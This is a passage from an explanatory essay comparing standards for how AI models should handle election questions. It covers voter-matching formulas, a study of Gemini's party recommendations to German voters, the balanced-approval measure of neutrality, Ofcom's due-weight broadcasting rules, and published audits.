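Voting advice applications have matched voters with parties since well before ChatGPT. StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask about 30 questions each. The German Wahl-O-Mat, which grew out of StemWijzer, asks users for their positions on up to 38 statements and then ranks the parties by how closely they agree with the user. The Dutch authority insists that such tools don't give voting advice, because they only show which parties fit the user's preferences, though many users probably don't notice the difference.

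A common way to calculate the match is to measure the distance between the voter and each party on every issue, multiply it by the issue's importance to the voter, and add up the results. The total is Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|, where *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's, and *w* is the importance. The party with the lowest total is the best match.

Suppose a voter places herself at 9 on immigration, 4 on taxes and 6 on climate, on scales from 1 to 11. Party A is at 8, 7 and 8, and Party B is at 5, 4 and 6. She gives immigration a weight of 5, taxes 2 and climate 1. Multiplying her distance from each party on each issue by the issue's weight gives totals of 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 for Party A and 20 + 0 + 0 = 20 for Party B. The lower total is the better match, so Party A ranks first even though Party B agrees with her exactly on taxes and climate. If she weighted all three issues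 equally, Party B would rank first.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether an ordinary AI model could do this job. They used data on 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and then answered a large academic survey. The survey recorded each person's position on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They gave Gemini 3 Flash this information in batches of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for. They left out age, class and education. They list the party each person had voted for among the uploaded data, but they also write that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini saw the votes, they could have influenced its choices.

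They then used experts' estimates of the parties' positions to compare Gemini's choice with the party each person had supported and the party the distance formula would pick. For just over half the voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than their own vote. For more than a third it was the same party, and for about 12% it was a worse match. The average gain was equivalent to a party being about 1.5 points closer on the 11-point scale for one issue of the highest importance.

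Atkinson and Saproza estimate that the gains were 43% larger for voters with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for voters with the least formal education than for those with the most. This is an advantage over traditional voting aids, whose users tend to be young, well educated and already interested in politics.

But Gemini's recommendations were uneven:

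| Party | Share who voted for it | Share the formula recommended | Share Gemini recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | just under 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Die Linke (left) | not comparable | 5% | under 2% |

Gemini recommended the AfD to about 600 more of the 6,022 voters than the formula did. The formula would have matched most of them with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini also hardly ever recommended the BSW, a small party that mixes left-wing economics with restrictive immigration policy. It recommended the Social Democrats to many voters whom the formula matched with Die Linke. As in the Dutch test, most of the wrong recommendations were for parties in the correct half of the political spectrum.

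The researchers can't say why. The AfD receives heavy press coverage, so it may appear more often in the model's training data. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push people who want less immigration toward the AfD.

The headline figure makes the benefits look more certain than they are. The study judged each vote by the same three issues it gave to Gemini, so anyone who had voted for other reasons could look mistaken. A voter who shares the AfD's view on immigration but considers the party extreme has not made a mistake by choosing the CDU. The researchers acknowledge that voters have many reasons the study left out. The study also tested only one model, and real users seldom describe their politics as three numbers with weights.

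Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters, and its reasons for disagreeing on the rest are unknown. Atkinson and Saproza conclude that Gemini can broadly replicate what a voting aid does, but they warn about its biases and lack of transparency. A short computer program would have matched the formula every time, and anyone could have checked its arithmetic.

The obvious compromise is to have the assistant conduct the conversation and leave the matching to a published formula. Zhu's research suggests that conversation helps. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a statement in Wahl-O-Mat click at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms. Participants without a university education were the most likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterward. An assistant can also ask voters which issues they care about, so they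 aren't limited to those in the questionnaire.

Matching treats candidates unequally by design, since the voter wants one to come out ahead. It is fair because it applies the same method to everyone. The method requires a known position for every candidate, so in American races it would depend on the kind of record described above. It also does little to help a voter choose between two candidates of the same party who agree on policy but differ in competence or honesty.

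### Seek balanced approval

Another standard is whether people on opposing sides approve of the answer, regardless of its word counts or sources. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral response as one with "maximum equal approval", meaning that both sides approve of it equally and as highly as possible.

The definition has two steps. It first rules out any response that another one could improve on for one side without costing approval on the other. Among those that remain, it picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides. The following figures are invented, with approval running from 0 to 1:

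| Response to a question about a disputed policy | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the policy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Argues against it | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Gives each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The refusal has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but both sides prefer the two-paragraph response, so the first step rules the refusal out. The other three responses remain because switching from one to another always lowers one side's approval. Of these, the two-paragraph response has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one. If the standard required approval to be equal but not high, the refusal would have been the neutral response.

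Stray and colleagues tried this on 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they took ten Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it, and turned them into questions for an assistant. Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) answered every question in their usual way. GPT also wrote three responses to each question: one for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the tradeoffs.

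The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their own position on four of the issues, read one response on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". That produced 208,152 ratings.

On a scale where 0.5 is indifference and 0.75 means "agree", the balanced response averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Both groups therefore approved of it, but only mildly. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other type of response did so on more than three.

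The models' usual responses did worse. GPT's scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side, and those from Claude, Gemini and Llama also scored higher with liberals. Grok's were almost even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but on 19 of the 20 issues another response scored higher with one side and no lower with the other. A test that measured only the gap between the two sides would have ranked Grok near the top.

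Participants gave their highest ratings, about 0.75, to responses that took their own side, but their approval of balanced responses was less than 10% lower on average. This matters to companies that may worry balance drives users away. The drop in approval was much larger on some subjects, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced response on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

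Asking the people who would have to trust an answer is a better test of fairness than having an AI judge apply a company's own rubric. But Stray and colleagues tested issues, not candidates. They deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to favor a carbon tax, over disputes about facts, whereas an answer about a candidate involves both.

On questions about candidates, seeking equal approval from both sides could work against accuracy. If one candidate has a fraud conviction, that candidate's supporters may mark down any answer that mentions it, while the opponent's supporters may mark down any answer that omits it. The answer with the highest equal approval might mention the conviction briefly and gently, however important it is. Campaigns could also urge their supporters to give low ratings until the wording changed.

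Stray and colleagues hypothesize that opposing groups would keep each other honest, since each would object to falsehoods that help the other. It would be safer to settle the facts first and use the groups' approval only to choose the wording and emphasis. The definition can also cover more than two groups, but it would be practically impossible to find enough supporters of each of California's 61 candidates for governor to rate an answer.

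### Give weight by public support

Ofcom's *Section six* (2024), part of the British media regulator's rules, requires broadcasters to give parties and independent candidates "due weight" rather than equal time during an election period. In deciding how much coverage each should get, broadcasters must consider evidence of past support, current support or both. They must also consider appropriate coverage for others with "significant views and perspectives".

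The rules are stricter for reports on a single constituency. If one candidate takes part, the broadcaster must offer the same chance to every candidate whose party has significant past or current support, and to independents with such support. The program can go ahead even if a candidate declines. Once nominations have closed, the report must also list all the candidates and their parties. A radio station that repeats a report during the day can give the full list once and then direct listeners to a website.

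This approach would suit the California race. An assistant could list all 61 candidates, describe the few with substantial support and link to information on the others.

British candidates can also complain to the regulator, Ofcom, while a complaint can still make a difference. Ofcom's *Holding broadcasters to account* describes a dedicated team that handles election complaints on a faster schedule, and an Election Committee drawn from Ofcom's board. The rules remain in force, and Ofcom's *Note to broadcasters* (2026) reminded stations of them before three parliamentary by-elections in June.

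New parties have the strongest grounds to object to Ofcom's approach. Ofcom's *Election Digest 2024* (2024), a collection of evidence to help broadcasters, explains that the regulator puts more weight on past election results than on current support such as opinion polls. Ofcom's *General election digest May 2025* (2025) presents past results over two election cycles. A party that has gained most of its support since those elections has few past results to count in its favour.

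British politics is changing fast enough to make this a practical problem. Labour won about 34% of the vote in the July 2024 general election and the Greens about 7%. A BBC projection from the May 2026 local elections put Reform UK first nationally with 26%, the Greens second with 18%, and Labour and the Conservatives on 17% each, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *How would each party have done* (2026).

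Suppose an assistant divided 600 words among the parties by vote share. Based on the 2024 results, Labour would get about 200 words and the Greens about 40. Based on the 2026 projection, the Greens would get slightly more than Labour. Ofcom doesn't use a formula like this, and local elections are an imperfect guide to a national vote, but the choice of evidence would still make a large difference.

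A standard based on polls would respond to change faster, but it would also reward short-lived surges. Either kind of evidence can also reinforce itself, because coverage helps candidates win support. Defenders can point to the full list of candidates and the allowance for significant views. Both help, but the allowance leaves the broadcaster to decide whose views are significant.

American primaries would be harder still, because past results can't distinguish between several Democrats seeking the same nomination, most of whom have never run statewide. An assistant would have to rely on polls, fundraising or endorsements, and the last two would favor candidates with rich or powerful friends.

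### Publish the standard and open it to audit

A company could also keep control of its answers but let outsiders check them. It would publish the rule it follows when asked about candidates, the instructions it gives the model and the results of its own tests, and give outsiders enough access to repeat those tests and run their own.

Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' political bias tests are proprietary, use opaque methods, and measure only liberal or conservative slant. The complaint about secrecy is too harsh on Anthropic, which released its test for others to run, but none of the companies' main tests involves asking people on both sides what they think of the answers. Stray and colleagues published their own questions, responses and ratings, so critics can rerun the study or dispute its choices.

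Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish study, objects that nobody can verify a chatbot's answers because the information behind them is hidden. She is right that outsiders can't trace a particular recommendation to its cause. But they can find a pattern without seeing inside the model, as she did in the Danish study. The Dutch authority also found its "vacuum cleaner effect" by comparing the profiles it sent with the recommendations that came back. An audit can therefore show that an assistant neglects a party even if nobody can explain why.

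Voters could receive the results on what Fisher and colleagues call a Political Nutrition Label. It would break down a system's political leanings, for example by showing economic and social questions separately, and describe likely sources of bias, including the training data and the makeup of the teams that developed and tested the model. Each country would need its own version, since a model can lean differently in different political systems.

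Labeling a model's bias doesn't eliminate its effects. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias. Many voters also won't read a label before asking about a school board race.

The reply is that a few attentive readers may be enough. If an audit in August showed that an assistant kept omitting a candidate, the campaign could ask for a correction before voting began. Journalists could compare companies, and a company would find it harder to quietly abandon a standard it had published.

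An audit alone can't settle what the standard should be, because a company could openly promise to favor incumbents and still pass every test. Disclosure therefore works best combined with one of the other five standards, each of which would be more credible with it.

### How the standards relate

Fisher and colleagues distinguish "uniform neutrality", in which everyone gets the same treatment, from "reflective neutrality", in which the system mirrors each user's bias. A curated record and weighting by public support are meant to achieve the first. ChatGPT's memory, which tilted answers slightly toward users' parties, resembles the second, although most users had not asked for it. Matching falls between them because the method is the same for everyone, but the result depends on criteria the voter has chosen to give.

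Researchers also disagree about whether each assistant needs to be neutral. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a variety of assistants with different, openly stated leanings could together approximate neutrality, as a choice of newspapers does. Stray and colleagues prefer some assistants that people on all sides trust, and worry about a public in which each group believes only its own assistant. The Japanese study is another reason to be cautious about relying on variety, since models from three companies all favored the Communist Party when advising left-wing voters.

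An assistant could apply different standards to different questions, using a decision tree like the one Fisher and colleagues describe. Someone who asks who is running could get the official list, and someone who asks where the candidates stand could get answers from a record. A voter who asks whom to support might first have to supply some criteria. Fisher and colleagues warn that such a scheme is transparent but rigid, and that real questions won't always fit its categories.

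| Standard | Fringe candidates | Unequal evidence | User control | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and refer | Same silence for all, which hurts the unknown most | Avoids the problem | Very low | Easy, by testing for refusals |
| Curated record | Same invitation for everyone on the ballot | Same questions for all, but may omit an incumbent's votes | Moderate, since the voter picks the subject | Easy, by comparing answers with the record |
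| Match to criteria | Can come first if their positions are known | Unreliable for candidates with no known position | High | Easy with a published formula, hard if the model decides |
| Balanced approval | Need enough supporters among the raters | Untested for candidates | Low | Costly, because it needs large surveys |
| Weight by support | A place on the list but little description | Follows support, not the amount of evidence | Low | Moderate, since results are public but the weighting takes judgment |
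| Published standard and audit | Depends on the standard | Can reveal gaps but not fill them | Moderate, since voters can choose an informed alternative | Easy for averages with enough access, hard for a single answer |
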